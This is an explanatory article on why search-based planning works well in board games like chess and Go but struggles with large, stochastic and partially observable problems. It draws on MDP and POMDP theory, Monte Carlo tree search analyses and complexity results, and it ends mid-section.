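# Why direct planning succeeds in board games but struggles in large, stochastic, partially observable domains

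## What direct planning is and what it needs

Direct planning is a way of choosing an action by examining possible futures at the moment of decision. It is also called search, lookahead or direct optimisation. A chess program that plans directly starts from the current position, tries out legal moves and the opponent's replies in memory, and plays the move that leads to the best result it can find. Once the opponent has replied, the program starts again from the new position. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked this way. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, largely did too.

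The main alternative to direct planning is a learned policy, a function, usually a neural network, that maps a situation straight to an action. A chess network, for example, can take in a position and output a move in a single pass, without trying any continuations. Most of the computation happens earlier, in training, when an algorithm adjusts the network over a very large number of example positions or practice games. After training, choosing a move takes almost no computation, whereas a planner has to work through possible continuations for every decision.

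Spreading computation in this way is called amortisation, a term that planning research took from statistics. In statistics, an iterative method works out the answer for each data point afresh, while an amortised method trains one function to produce answers for all of them. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) uses this distinction to classify the algorithms of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. It classes most existing planners as iterative and most methods that learn a policy by trial and error as amortised.

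### Millidge's claim

Beren Millidge, that paper's first author, returned to the distinction at the end of 2022 in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post written at the AI safety company Conjecture. Millidge wrote that research had found direct optimisation extremely effective in narrow, known domains such as board games. It seemed to struggle much more where there are very large numbers of states and actions, where chance plays a big part, and where the planner cannot observe the true state. The last is a problem, Millidge wrote, because planning over beliefs about the state is "vastly more computationally taxing" than planning with the state itself. Millidge also listed continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, as a difficulty, but in a footnote attributed this to nobody having yet found a good algorithm.

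Millidge immediately qualified the claim, adding that the gap was closing and that the planners closing it almost always contained learned parts. A learned policy can suggest good candidate actions for the search to start from. A learned value estimate, which predicts how well things will turn out from a given position, can replace the rest of a line that the search has no time to follow. Millidge's examples were AlphaGo and EfficientZero, a program that plays Atari video games.

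The post cites no studies in support of the claim, and "struggle" could mean three things. A planner might need more computing than anyone can supply, it might run within its budget but lose to a learned policy with the same budget, or it might beat the learned policy by too little to justify the extra time. Evidence for one of these does not necessarily support the others. All three concern planners with limited computing. With unlimited computing, as Millidge points out, a direct optimiser finds the best action without needing examples. A chess planner can start from the rules alone, while a purely learned player would have to see millions of games.

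### States, actions and simulators

Researchers usually write the planning problem down as a Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, build it from four parts: a set of states $S$; a set of actions $A$; a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, which gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$; and a reward function $R(s,a)$. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, whatever happened before. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state under the best possible behaviour then satisfies

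$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, V^*(s') \Big].$$

The best action maximizes the sum of immediate reward and expected later value. A planner only has to find the best action for the present state, so it unrolls the equation from there instead of solving it for every state. The maximum becomes branches for the planner's own actions, and the sum over possible outcomes becomes branches for chance. The planner repeats this for as many steps as matter to the decision, a number called the horizon.

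Unrolling the equation requires a simulator, a program that returns a next state and a reward for any given state and action. The planner must be able to query any state in any order and return to the same state repeatedly, which *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) calls reversible access. The physical world does not allow this. For example, a robot that has dropped a glass cannot go back to the moment before and try a firmer grip. Some simulators return every possible next state with its probability, while others return a single random sample. Full probabilities give a planner more information but are usually the hardest kind of model to obtain, whereas anyone who can act in the world can collect samples by moving forward through it.

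Moerland and his co-authors also distinguish planning from learning more sharply than most. They define a planner as a program that uses a model and keeps only a local solution, which covers the current state and its surroundings, and then discards it. Reinforcement learning keeps a global solution, such as a policy that covers all states. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, has both a model and a global solution, so they class it as model-based reinforcement learning. Calling such a program "a planner" therefore describes only one part of it. The part that matters here is search at play, which a program runs while choosing a move, as opposed to search during training.

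### Searching a game tree

A two-player game adds an opponent to the MDP, which programs classically handle with minimax. The program assigns each finished game a value, typically +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and works backwards. It gives each earlier position the highest value among the positions one move ahead if it is the program's turn, or the lowest if it is the opponent's.

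Suppose the opponent has two replies to move A, one leading to a win for the program and the other to a loss, while both replies to move B lead to a draw. Minimax gives A a value of −1, because a competent opponent will pick the reply that beats the program, and gives B a value of 0, so the program plays B. If the program has already evaluated B, it can reject A as soon as it finds the reply that leads to a loss, without examining the other one, a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning.

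Chess and Go games are too long for a program to search every line to the end. A minimax program therefore stops after some number of plies (moves by one player) and estimates the value of the positions it has reached. Deep Blue made these estimates with a formula that its engineers had built in. Expectimax, a variant for games with dice, averages over the possible rolls, weighting each by its probability. *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods* (Browne, Powley et al., 2012) notes that pruning becomes harder once the tree contains chance nodes such as these rolls.

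Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS, does without the value estimate in its basic form. It builds the tree unevenly, by repeating four steps until time runs out:

1. In the *selection* step the program walks down from the current position through the tree it has built so far, until it comes to a node with a move it has not yet tried.
2. *Expansion* adds that move to the tree as a new node.
3. In the *simulation* step the program plays on from the new node to the end of the game, in the simplest case with random moves. Such a simulated continuation is a rollout.
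4. *Backpropagation* carries the result back up the path and updates the visit count and average score of every node along it.

Everything hangs on the selection step, which has to divide a limited number of rollouts between moves that look good and moves that have hardly had a chance. The standard rule comes from the mathematics of slot machines with unknown payouts. With scores between 0 and 1, it picks the move $j$ with the highest value of

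$$\bar{X}_j + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{n_j}},$$

where $\bar{X}_j$ is the move's average score so far, $n_j$ is the number of times the program has tried it, and $n$ is the number of tries for all the moves together. The second term is a bonus for neglect. Say a program has tried one move 80 times, with an average of 0.60, and another 20 times, with an average of 0.50. The rule gives the first move 0.60 + 0.34 = 0.94 and the second 0.50 + 0.68 = 1.18, so the next rollout goes to the second move even though it looks worse. As its visits pile up, the bonus shrinks and the average takes over.

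The rule also corrects a weakness of plain random sampling. In the example with moves A and B, random replies would give both moves the same average, a draw. But the program also applies the rule at the opponent's nodes, from the opponent's side, so more and more rollouts go through the losing reply to A, and A's average falls towards its minimax value of −1. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, replaced the rollouts with a neural network's value estimate.

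### When the state is hidden

In an MDP, the outcome of an action may be uncertain, but the agent always knows its current state. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, drops that assumption and adds a set of observations and a function $O(s',a,o)$, which gives the probability of receiving observation $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. Kaelbling and her co-authors give the example of a robot in an office building where a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. A robot that reacted only to its latest observation would do the same thing in every place that looked alike.

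The remedy is to keep a belief state $b$, a probability for every possible state given everything the agent has done and seen. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o) \sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}.$$

The sum gives the probability that the action led to each state. The factor in front of it gives more weight to states that fit the observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. Once the agent has the new belief, it can forget the history, because the belief already contains all the relevant information from it.

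Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with the tiger problem, now the field's standard small example. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. The agent gains 10 points for opening the door with the reward and loses 100 for opening the door with the tiger. It can instead listen, which loses 1 point, and it hears a growl from the correct side 85 percent of the time. Whenever the agent opens a door, the problem starts over with the tiger behind a random door.

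At the start the belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.5. Listening does not move the tiger, so only the growl changes the belief. After one growl from the left it is

$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.5}{0.85 \times 0.5 + 0.15 \times 0.5} = 0.85,$$

and after a second it is 0.7225 / (0.7225 + 0.0225), or about 0.97. Had the second growl come from the right, the two would have cancelled and the belief would be back at 0.5. The average payoff for opening the right-hand door follows directly.

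| Growls heard, all from the left | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Average reward for opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

An agent with one action left should open a door only if its belief is above 0.90 or below 0.10. Otherwise it should listen, because losing 1 point is better than the expected loss from opening a door. With two actions left, it should always listen first, because opening a door randomizes the tiger's position again and makes what the agent knew useless. An agent that acts indefinitely, with later rewards discounted, should listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is right only 65 percent of the time, the required difference rises to five.

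Finding the most probable state and acting as if it were certain is a very simple and bad approximation, according to MIT's *Discrete partially observable domains* (2025), a set of lecture slides. The table shows why. After one growl, the most probable state is "tiger on the left", so the agent opens the right-hand door and loses 6.5 points on average. The agent acts the same way whether its belief is 0.85 or 0.97, although the right decision depends on the difference. It also has no reason to listen, because it assumes it already knows the state.

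A planner that does this properly searches a tree of beliefs. The tree still branches on the planner's actions, but it also branches on every observation the planner might receive. Listening, for example, leads to one node for a growl from the left and another for a growl from the right, each with its own updated belief. The beliefs are the states of a new, larger MDP, so expectimax and MCTS still apply. But even with two hidden states, the belief can be any probability from 0 to 1, and with a thousand hidden states, describing a single node takes a thousand numbers. Updating that node exactly with the formula above can take a million multiplications, one for each pair of old and new states.

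### What board games supply

Chess and Go are what Browne and colleagues call combinatorial games, in which two players with strictly opposed interests take turns making discrete moves, nothing is random, and both players see the full state of the game. These properties are unusually favorable for planning.

- The rules are exact. A program that knows them can compute the position after any legal move without error, twenty moves deep as reliably as one move deep.
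- Resets are free. The program can return to any position and try something else, as many times as its clock allows.
- The state is visible, so there is no belief to maintain.
- Legal moves are few enough to list. Go is the hard case, and even there a player has at most 361 points to choose from, plus a pass.
- The game ends with a clear result, and nobody has to argue about what counts as winning.

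Few problems outside games offer all of these. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student at Berkeley working on robot arms, said in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) that the celebrated results had all come from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". Simulators of robot arms got the basic physics right but missed the details of touching a surface, and screwing on a bottle cap depends mostly on those details. A self-driving car also lacks a clear result to maximise, because its designers must first decide how to weigh speed against the law and human life.

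Other games relax only some of these conditions. Backgammon has dice, but its rules are exact and players can see the whole board. In poker, players can't see each other's cards, but they know what is in the deck and can easily count the winnings. This makes games useful for finding out which condition a planner depends on.

Full visibility spares a planner from tracking beliefs and also reduces how much of the game it must consider. In his thesis, *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), Martin Schmid considers the smallest set of states relevant to the current decision. When everything is visible, this set contains only the current state and the states that can follow from it. Together they form a subgame, a complete game whose solution doesn't depend on how anyone would have played elsewhere. A chess program at move 30 can therefore discard its analysis of positions that can no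 longer arise.

This stops being true when there is an opponent and hidden information. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm show this with a coin game in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017). The coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only player 1 sees it. Player 1 can either sell the coin, gaining 50 cents if it is heads and losing 50 cents if it is tails, or play on. If player 1 plays on, player 2 guesses the side. Player 1 loses a dollar if the guess is correct and gains a dollar if it is wrong.

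Player 2's best strategy is to guess heads a quarter of the time. Playing is then worth 50 cents to player 1 on heads and minus 50 cents on tails, the same as selling, so player 1's average gain is zero. A fifty-fifty guess, which seems right when the guessing stage is considered alone, would let player 1 gain an average of 25 cents per round by selling every head for 50 cents and playing every tail for an average of zero. If the two sale prices were swapped, player 2's best strategy would be to guess heads three quarters of the time, even though the guessing stage would be the same.

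In the tiger problem, the accuracy of a growl is a fixed number. In the coin game, however, player 2's belief depends on which coins player 1 chooses to play, and that choice depends on the payoff of a branch that player 2 never reaches. A planner in such a game cannot start from a single position, or even from a single belief that it takes as given. *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (Neil Burch and colleagues, 2013) therefore defines a subgame with hidden information as a forest, a collection of trees that must include all the positions a player cannot tell apart. In chess, every such group contains a single position, so the forest is just one tree.

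### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on Millidge's claim. Theorems can show how fast the number of futures grows, or how hard a class of problems is for any algorithm, but they mostly describe worst cases, and the problems people care about may be easier. Controlled experiments come closer to showing cause and effect. Researchers run the same program with and without search, or add chance to a game that had none, and measure the change. But many of these domains are small, and a result may reflect the particular program as much as the difficulty being studied.

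Matches against strong players test complete systems at full scale, but a win rarely shows how much came from search and how much from training or a larger computer. Planners used outside games face real deadlines and imperfect simulators, which no tournament can imitate. However, engineers install them where they expect planning to work, and seldom publish the projects they abandon.

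## How the cost of looking ahead grows

If every position offers $b$ legal moves, there are $b^d$ positions after $d$ plies. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, puts the branching factor $b$ at about 35 for chess and 250 for Go, and the length of a game at about 80 and 150 plies. A program that followed every line to the end would have to visit about $10^{123}$ positions in chess and $10^{360}$ in Go.

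Alpha-beta pruning helps a great deal. To prove that a position is worth at least some value, a program needs one move of its own at each turn, plus every reply to it. To prove that the position is worth no more than that, it needs all of its own moves, but only one reply to each. Either way it has a free choice at only every other ply. Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, give the resulting minimum number of end positions, which Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore had worked out earlier:

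$$b^{\lceil d/2 \rceil} + b^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor} - 1$$

The brackets round $d/2$ up and down. For chess at six plies the minimum is 85,749 positions, against 1.8 billion without pruning.

A program only gets this saving if it tries the best move first. It doesn't know in advance which move that is, but good programs guess well. Plaat and his co-authors measured three tournament programs, for chess, checkers and Othello. At deeply searched positions where one good enough move let the program stop, the first move it tried was good enough more than 90 percent of the time. In published figures, four chess programs searched trees 1.2 to 2.2 times the minimum size. Recognising positions that can be reached by different move orders shrinks the minimal chess tree by another factor of four at nine plies. Board-game programs therefore already get most of the saving the formula allows, which roughly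 doubles the depth they can search, but the tree still grows exponentially with depth.

Chance makes the tree wider. If each move has $c$ possible random outcomes, every ply multiplies the number of positions by $b \cdot c$, and the full tree has $(b \cdot c)^d$ end positions. Backgammon has 21 distinct rolls of two dice and about 20 legal moves for each roll (Tesauro, 1995, *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*), which makes about 420 branches per ply. *Backgammon AI*, which describes an earlier program, gives about 17 legal moves per roll in positions from actual games and about 40 on an average board.

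Very large action sets also increase the computation needed to look ahead, even without chance events. In StarCraft II, a real-time video game in which players run an economy and command hundreds of units, a single action combines one of several hundred commands with any subset of the player's units, a target, and the time of the next action. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) reports about $10^{26}$ possible choices per step for the program AlphaStar.

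A planner that searches a billion nodes without pruning reaches a depth of $9 / \log_{10} b$, where $b$ now includes the chance outcomes. The last column shows how much deeper it could search on a computer a thousand times faster.

| Game | Branches per ply | Depth with a billion nodes | Extra depth from a thousand times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello | 10 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| Chess | 35 | 5.8 | 1.9 |
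| Go | 250 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| Backgammon | 420 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| StarCraft II | $10^{26}$ | 0.35 | 0.12 |

The backgammon depth is slightly too low, since a player who is about to move has already seen the first roll. Counting only 20 branches for that ply raises the depth to just under 4. In StarCraft II, a billion nodes would cover one in $10^{17}$ of the options for the first step. The StarCraft row isn't strictly comparable with the others, because a step lasts a fraction of a second and even a full ply would look much less far ahead than a chess move. On the other hand, many of the $10^{26}$ actions are near-duplicates, such as sending the same unit to two neighbouring points, and a sensible planner wouldn't list them separately.

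In the table, Go's search tree is much closer in width to backgammon's than to chess's. Search-based programs still became superhuman at Go, so the width of the tree can't fully explain why direct planning succeeds in some domains and struggles in others.

### Many states or many branches

Millidge's claim mentions large numbers of states and actions together, but they affect a planner very differently. Chess has about $10^{46}$ possible states and backgammon about $10^{20}$, according to TU Chemnitz's lecture slides *TD-Gammon*, yet backgammon's tree is twelve times wider than that of chess at every ply.

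The number of states matters for methods that solve a whole MDP at once, since they must store and update a value for every state. With $N$ states, just reading the table of transition probabilities can take $N^2$ steps. A planner that starts from the present state only has to consider the states it can reach within its horizon. For example, a token that can step left or right on an endless line has infinitely many states, but ten steps of lookahead involve only 1,024 sequences of moves, which end on 11 different squares.

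A huge state space becomes a problem for search when chance can move the agent to many different states. A gust of wind, for example, may push a drone to any of countless positions, so the number of outcomes $c$ is practically infinite. A planner that examined them all would never finish the first ply.

### Sparse sampling

A planner doesn't have to examine all of them, as Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, proved. Their algorithm needs only a simulator that returns one random next state at a time. With $k$ actions, a sample width $C$ and a horizon $H$, it works as follows:

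1. From the current state, call the simulator $C$ times for each action. This gives $kC$ next states.
2. Do the same from each of those states, and so on until the tree is $H$ steps deep.
3. Give the states at the bottom a value of zero.
4. Work back up. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the average value of its $C$ sampled next states, and the value of a state is that of its best action.
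5. Take the best action at the root, throw the tree away, and start again from wherever the action leads.

With two actions and three samples of each, the tree has 6 nodes after one step, 36 after two and $6^H$ at depth $H$. Planning requires only the average value of the possible outcomes, which a few samples can estimate well even though they represent the full range of outcomes poorly. Errors accumulate from level to level, but discounting shrinks them at each step toward the root, which limits the total error.

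Suppose that no single reward exceeds $R_{\max}$, so that no state is worth more than $V_{\max} = R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. For the resulting behaviour to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value from every state, it is enough to set

$$\lambda = \frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^2}{4}, \qquad H = \left\lceil \log_\gamma \frac{\lambda}{V_{\max}} \right\rceil, \qquad C = \frac{V_{\max}^2}{\lambda^2}\left(2H \ln\frac{kHV_{\max}^2}{\lambda^2} + \ln\frac{R_{\max}}{\lambda}\right).$$

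The running time is then of order $(kC)^H$. The number of states does not appear in these formulas, so the guarantee holds even when there are infinitely many states, but the running time grows exponentially with the horizon $H$.

With two actions, rewards of at most 1, a discount of 0.9 and an allowed error of 0.1 (one percent of the largest possible value), $\lambda$ is 0.00025, the horizon is 101 steps, the sample width is about 8.6 trillion, and the running time for a single decision is about $10^{1337}$ steps. Kearns and his co-authors suggest sampling less at deeper levels, where errors matter less. This reduces the running time to about its square root, which is still more than $10^{660}$ steps. If actions have fixed outcomes, one sample of each is enough, and the same horizon needs a tree with $2^{101}$ leaves, or about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$. Most of the exponent in this example therefore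 comes from the repeated sampling that random outcomes require.

Nobody would run the algorithm with these settings, and a bound this loose is weak evidence that real problems are hard. The paper's other theorem is more informative. It describes a binary tree with a single reward at a randomly chosen end point, $\log_\gamma \varepsilon$ steps down. In the worst case, any planner that has only a simulator must search for that reward, and the number of simulator calls grows like 2 to the power of the depth. With a discount of 0.9 and an error of 0.1, the reward is 22 steps away and the search takes about 4 million calls, which is feasible. With the same error and a discount of 0.99, which is not extreme, the reward is 229 steps away and the search takes about $10^{69}$ calls.

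### What is proved about Monte Carlo tree search

Sparse sampling puts as much effort into hopeless actions as into promising ones. MCTS avoids this waste, and its most common version, UCT, uses the selection rule with the logarithmic bonus described earlier. *Bandit Based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006) introduced UCT and proved that it is consistent, meaning that its choice converges on the best action as the number of simulations grows.

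Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, called the original proof incomplete. The bonus comes from a slot-machine problem in which payouts don't depend on how often anyone has played, but in a tree, a move's average score drifts as the search below it changes which moves it favors. They recovered the result for actions with fixed outcomes, using a bonus that grows as a power of the number of visits instead of its logarithm. Cömer and colleagues extended their proof to random outcomes in 2025, according to *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026).

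A planner that is guaranteed to converge on the best plan can still take extremely long to find it. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) gives an example in which the planner faces a chain of $D$ decisions, say 20, and can stop or go on at each one. Stopping at once gives a reward of 0.95, stopping one step later gives 0.90, and so on down to 0 at the last step. Going on all 20 times gives 1. The best plan is therefore to keep going, but until the planner has tried the full sequence, the highest reward it can see comes from stopping immediately.

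Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, repaired a slip in the original proof and extended it to the rule that AlphaGo and its successors use. Leaving aside the preferences of the policy network, that rule picks the move with the highest

$$\bar{X}_j + c\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{n_j + 1},$$

where $c$ is a constant and the other symbols mean the same as in UCT's rule. Stopping scores at least 0.05 more than going on, so the bonus has to make up the difference. This limits the visits that get through to the next position to about $cD\sqrt{n}$. With $c = 2$, a billion simulations at the root send at most about 1.3 million to the second position and 45,000 to the third. Run backwards from the end of the chain, the square roots become squares, and the number of simulations needed grows as an exponential of an exponential. For 20 steps the formula gives at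 least $2^{256}$, or about $10^{77}$. Plain breadth-first search, which tries everything in order, would find the reward in about a million steps. (Orseau and Munos print $2^{2048}$ for this case, apparently because they used natural logarithms where their formula has logarithms to base 2.) UCT's own logarithmic bonus does even worse.

Coquelin and Munos also proposed a safe version of UCT, with a much larger bonus for positions near the root. It never gets stuck for as long as UCT does, but it samples all moves almost equally for a time exponential in the depth, even in a tree where one branch is plainly better. UCT is fast on easy trees because it soon favors moves with good early results, but it is slow on the chain because early results there are misleading.

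### Search traps

The chain is artificial, but chess contains something like it. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) defines a search trap as a position that a player reaches by a mistaken move and from which the opponent can force a win. In a level-$k$ trap the forced win takes $k$ plies, so a minimax search of depth $k + 1$ always detects the trap.

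A study of 200 games between grandmasters found that, after 47 plies, the player to move could fall into a trap of level 5 or less in about 12 percent of positions. Go has few such positions, if any, because a player wins by accumulating territory over the whole board and a game rarely ends abruptly, whereas a chess game ends as soon as one piece, the king, is checkmated.

They then gave UCT as many nodes as minimax needs to find the trap, and compared its score for the losing move with its score for the move it ranked highest. A certain loss scores −1. Each row covers one chess position.

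| Trap level | Score for UCT's preferred move | Score for the losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

At levels 5 and 7, the losing move is almost indistinguishable from the best one. Starting UCT inside the trap, with ten times the nodes minimax needs, generally didn't help at these levels, although some runs found a level-7 win. In the level-7 trap, UCT spent nearly 95 percent of its time more than seven plies deep, following lines that looked promising, while the refutation was closer to the root.

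Better evaluation of positions did not fix this. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012), by the same three researchers, replaced UCT's random rollouts with the evaluation formula of GNU Chess, a conventional chess program. With 50,000 simulations per move, UCT was only about as strong as a two-ply minimax search using the same formula. When neither side had chess knowledge, however, UCT scored 74 to 96 percent against minimax with similar numbers of nodes. Which search works better therefore depends on the tree's shape and the program's knowledge as well as the branching factor. This partly explains the puzzle of Go, where the tree is wide but seldom contains sudden losses.

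More search can even make decisions worse. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024) prove this for UCT in an invented family of games where every wrong move by a winning player loses, even if the program evaluates each position perfectly. When UCT explores too widely, it averages over so many bad continuations that good and bad moves end up with the same score. But the theorem requires an exploration constant of about 8,500 for a search of 1,000 nodes, while Ramanujan and his co-authors had used 0.4 for chess. The theorem is therefore weak evidence of a problem in practical programs, although the 2024 paper also reports the effect in experiments.

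### What the bounds leave out

All the worst cases above are for search without value estimates, which reduce its depth, or move proposals, which reduce its width. Silver and his co-authors name these as the two ways to shrink a search.

Kearns and his co-authors point out that a planner can replace the zeros at the bottom of its tree with value estimates. This can greatly shorten the horizon it needs. With a discount of 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, a zero may be wrong by as much as 10, and discounting takes 44 steps to shrink that error below 0.1. If the estimates are never wrong by more than 0.2, seven steps are enough. With two actions at each step and no randomness, the tree shrinks from about 18 trillion end points to 128.

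Considering only a few proposed moves at each position lowers the base of the exponential. If a learned policy could narrow Go's 250 moves to five good candidates, a search of a billion nodes would reach almost 13 plies instead of fewer than 4. But if the best move is not among the five, searching them more deeply will not find it.

Neither saving is guaranteed, because both depend on whether a position contains clues about its future. In the binary tree with one hidden reward, every path looks the same until the last step, so an estimate has no clues to use. For the chain of 20 decisions, Orseau and Munos assume that the search scores positions only by the rewards it has collected. An estimate that gave early positions a high value because the chain ends well would remove the difficulty. Chess and Go positions are full of such clues. In chess, for example, an extra rook usually wins, and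 a player can see the rook without searching.

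## The computational complexity of planning with hidden states

A planner that can see the state must choose one action for each state at each step. If the state is hidden, the right action may depend on everything the agent has observed so far, so a complete plan has to specify an action for every possible sequence of observations. Kaelbling and colleagues represent such a plan as a policy tree. The agent takes the action at the root, follows the branch that matches its observation, and repeats this at the next node.

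In the tiger problem, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and the agent hears growls that don't reliably reveal which one. The problem has 2 states, 3 actions and 2 observations. A policy tree for four steps has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 nodes, and each node can hold any of the 3 actions, so there are $3^{15}$ = 14,348,907 different trees. For five steps there are about 618 trillion. If the agent could see the tiger, it would only have to work out the value of each state at each step, starting from the last. That takes one multiplication for every combination of state, action and next state, or 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 per step, so four steps take 48 multiplications and five take 60.

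A planner doesn't have to compare all 14 million trees, because most of them are not the best choice for any belief. Kaelbling and her co-authors found that only five of the 27 two-step trees are best for some belief. The planner can use just those five as branches when it builds three-step trees, which leaves 3 × 5² = 75 candidates instead of 2,187. But the exponent is the number of observations, so 15 observations and just two useful trees give 32,768 candidates for each action. Their method avoided building the full list, but in 1998 it still became impractical above about 15 states and 15 observations.

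The tiger problem is also easier than it looks because the order of the growls doesn't matter. After 20 listens there are about a million possible sequences of growls but only 21 possible beliefs ($n + 1$ for $n$ listens), one for each number of growls from the left. A planner that recognises equal beliefs can merge their branches, much as a chess program merges different move orders that reach the same position. Other problems may not have this shortcut. Kaelbling and her co-authors knew of no formula for an upper limit on the memory an optimal plan needs, and for some problems that go on forever, no finite amount is enough.

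### Complexity classes

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how the time or memory needed to solve it grows with the length $n$ of its description. Polynomial growth stays below some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$, while exponential growth is like $2^n$. To fit planning into this scheme, they turn it into the yes-or-no question of whether there is a plan whose expected reward reaches a given threshold.

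Each class in the table contains all the classes above it. The problem in the last column is complete for its class, meaning it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it. A fast method for a complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in the class.

| Class | What it takes to solve the problem | Complete planning problem |
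|---|---|---|
| P | Polynomial time | One agent, visible state |
| NP | Polynomial time to check a proposed solution | One agent, hidden state, no observations at all |
| PSPACE | Polynomial memory, for as long as necessary | One agent, hidden state, finite horizon |
| EXP | Exponential time | Chess or Go on a board of any size |
| NEXP | Exponential time to check a proposed solution | Two or more cooperating agents with separate observations |
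| 2-EXP | Doubly exponential time, like $2^{2^n}$ | The hardest two-player games with private information |

The three single-agent results come from *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987). They are strong evidence that hiding the state makes planning harder, but not proof, because nobody has shown that PSPACE is larger than P. Later work showed that even finding a nearly optimal plan, one within a constant error of the best value, is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) discusses this result.

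In these theorems, chance affects the difficulty of planning much less than hidden states do. When the state is visible, planning takes polynomial time whether or not outcomes are random. Extra processors can speed up planning enormously when outcomes are fixed, but Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that this is unlikely to work when outcomes are random.

Another of their results is that, most likely, no program can act optimally in every hidden-state problem with polynomial time and memory at each decision, even after unlimited computation beforehand. Training a neural network is computation beforehand, so in the worst case a learned policy faces the same limit as a planner. Golowich and colleagues extended a related result to nearly optimal behaviour. Under standard assumptions, there are problems in which no good policy has a short description, so no network of reasonable size could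 store one. The theorems therefore give no reason to expect learned policies to cope better with hidden states than planners do.

Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, proved that the threshold question is undecidable if the agent goes on acting forever, which means no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. This is true even with a discount factor, but it matters little in practice there because a planner can still approximate the best value to any desired precision by planning over a long enough finite horizon. It just can't always determine which side of the threshold the exact value is on. Without discounting, even approximating the best value is undecidable.

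Planning for several cooperating agents is harder than planning for one. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that planning for even two agents is NEXP-complete, provided the horizon is shorter than the number of states. NEXP is known to be larger than P, so the problem is provably intractable. It remains intractable even if the agents' combined observations reveal the state exactly.

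In the proof, each agent receives the coordinates of one square on a large board and must say which tile belongs there. The agents cannot communicate, and they are certain to avoid a penalty only if their answers always fit a single legal tiling of the whole board. Each coordinate takes only twenty bits on a board with a million squares on each side, so a short problem description can require a plan with a trillion entries, one for each square.

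Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess on an $n \times n$ board is complete for exponential time, and J. M. Robson proved the same for Go under Japanese rules in 1983. *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information* (Reif, 1984) shows that when each player can keep part of the position private, deciding who wins the hardest games is complete for doubly exponential time. For $n = 10$, exponential growth ($2^n$) gives about a thousand steps and doubly exponential growth ($2^{2^n}$) about $10^{308}$. But Reif chose these games because they are as hard as any reasonable game of this kind can be, so the theorem doesn't show that poker, or any other game people actually play, is equally hard.

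Chess belongs to a higher complexity class than planning with a hidden state because the two results measure the input differently. The description of an MDP or POMDP normally lists every state, whereas a few pages of rules define all of the roughly $10^{46}$ chess positions. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (2000), in *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, found that a very compact description puts optimal planning beyond polynomial time even without hidden states. A fair comparison therefore keeps the form of description fixed. When the states are listed, hiding them raises the best known running time from polynomial to exponential. In games defined by compact rules, private information raises it from exponential to doubly exponential.

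### The curse of history and the curse of dimensionality

When the state is hidden, a planner can plan over histories or beliefs. Let $S$, $A$ and $O$ now be the numbers of states, actions and observations, and $H$ the horizon.

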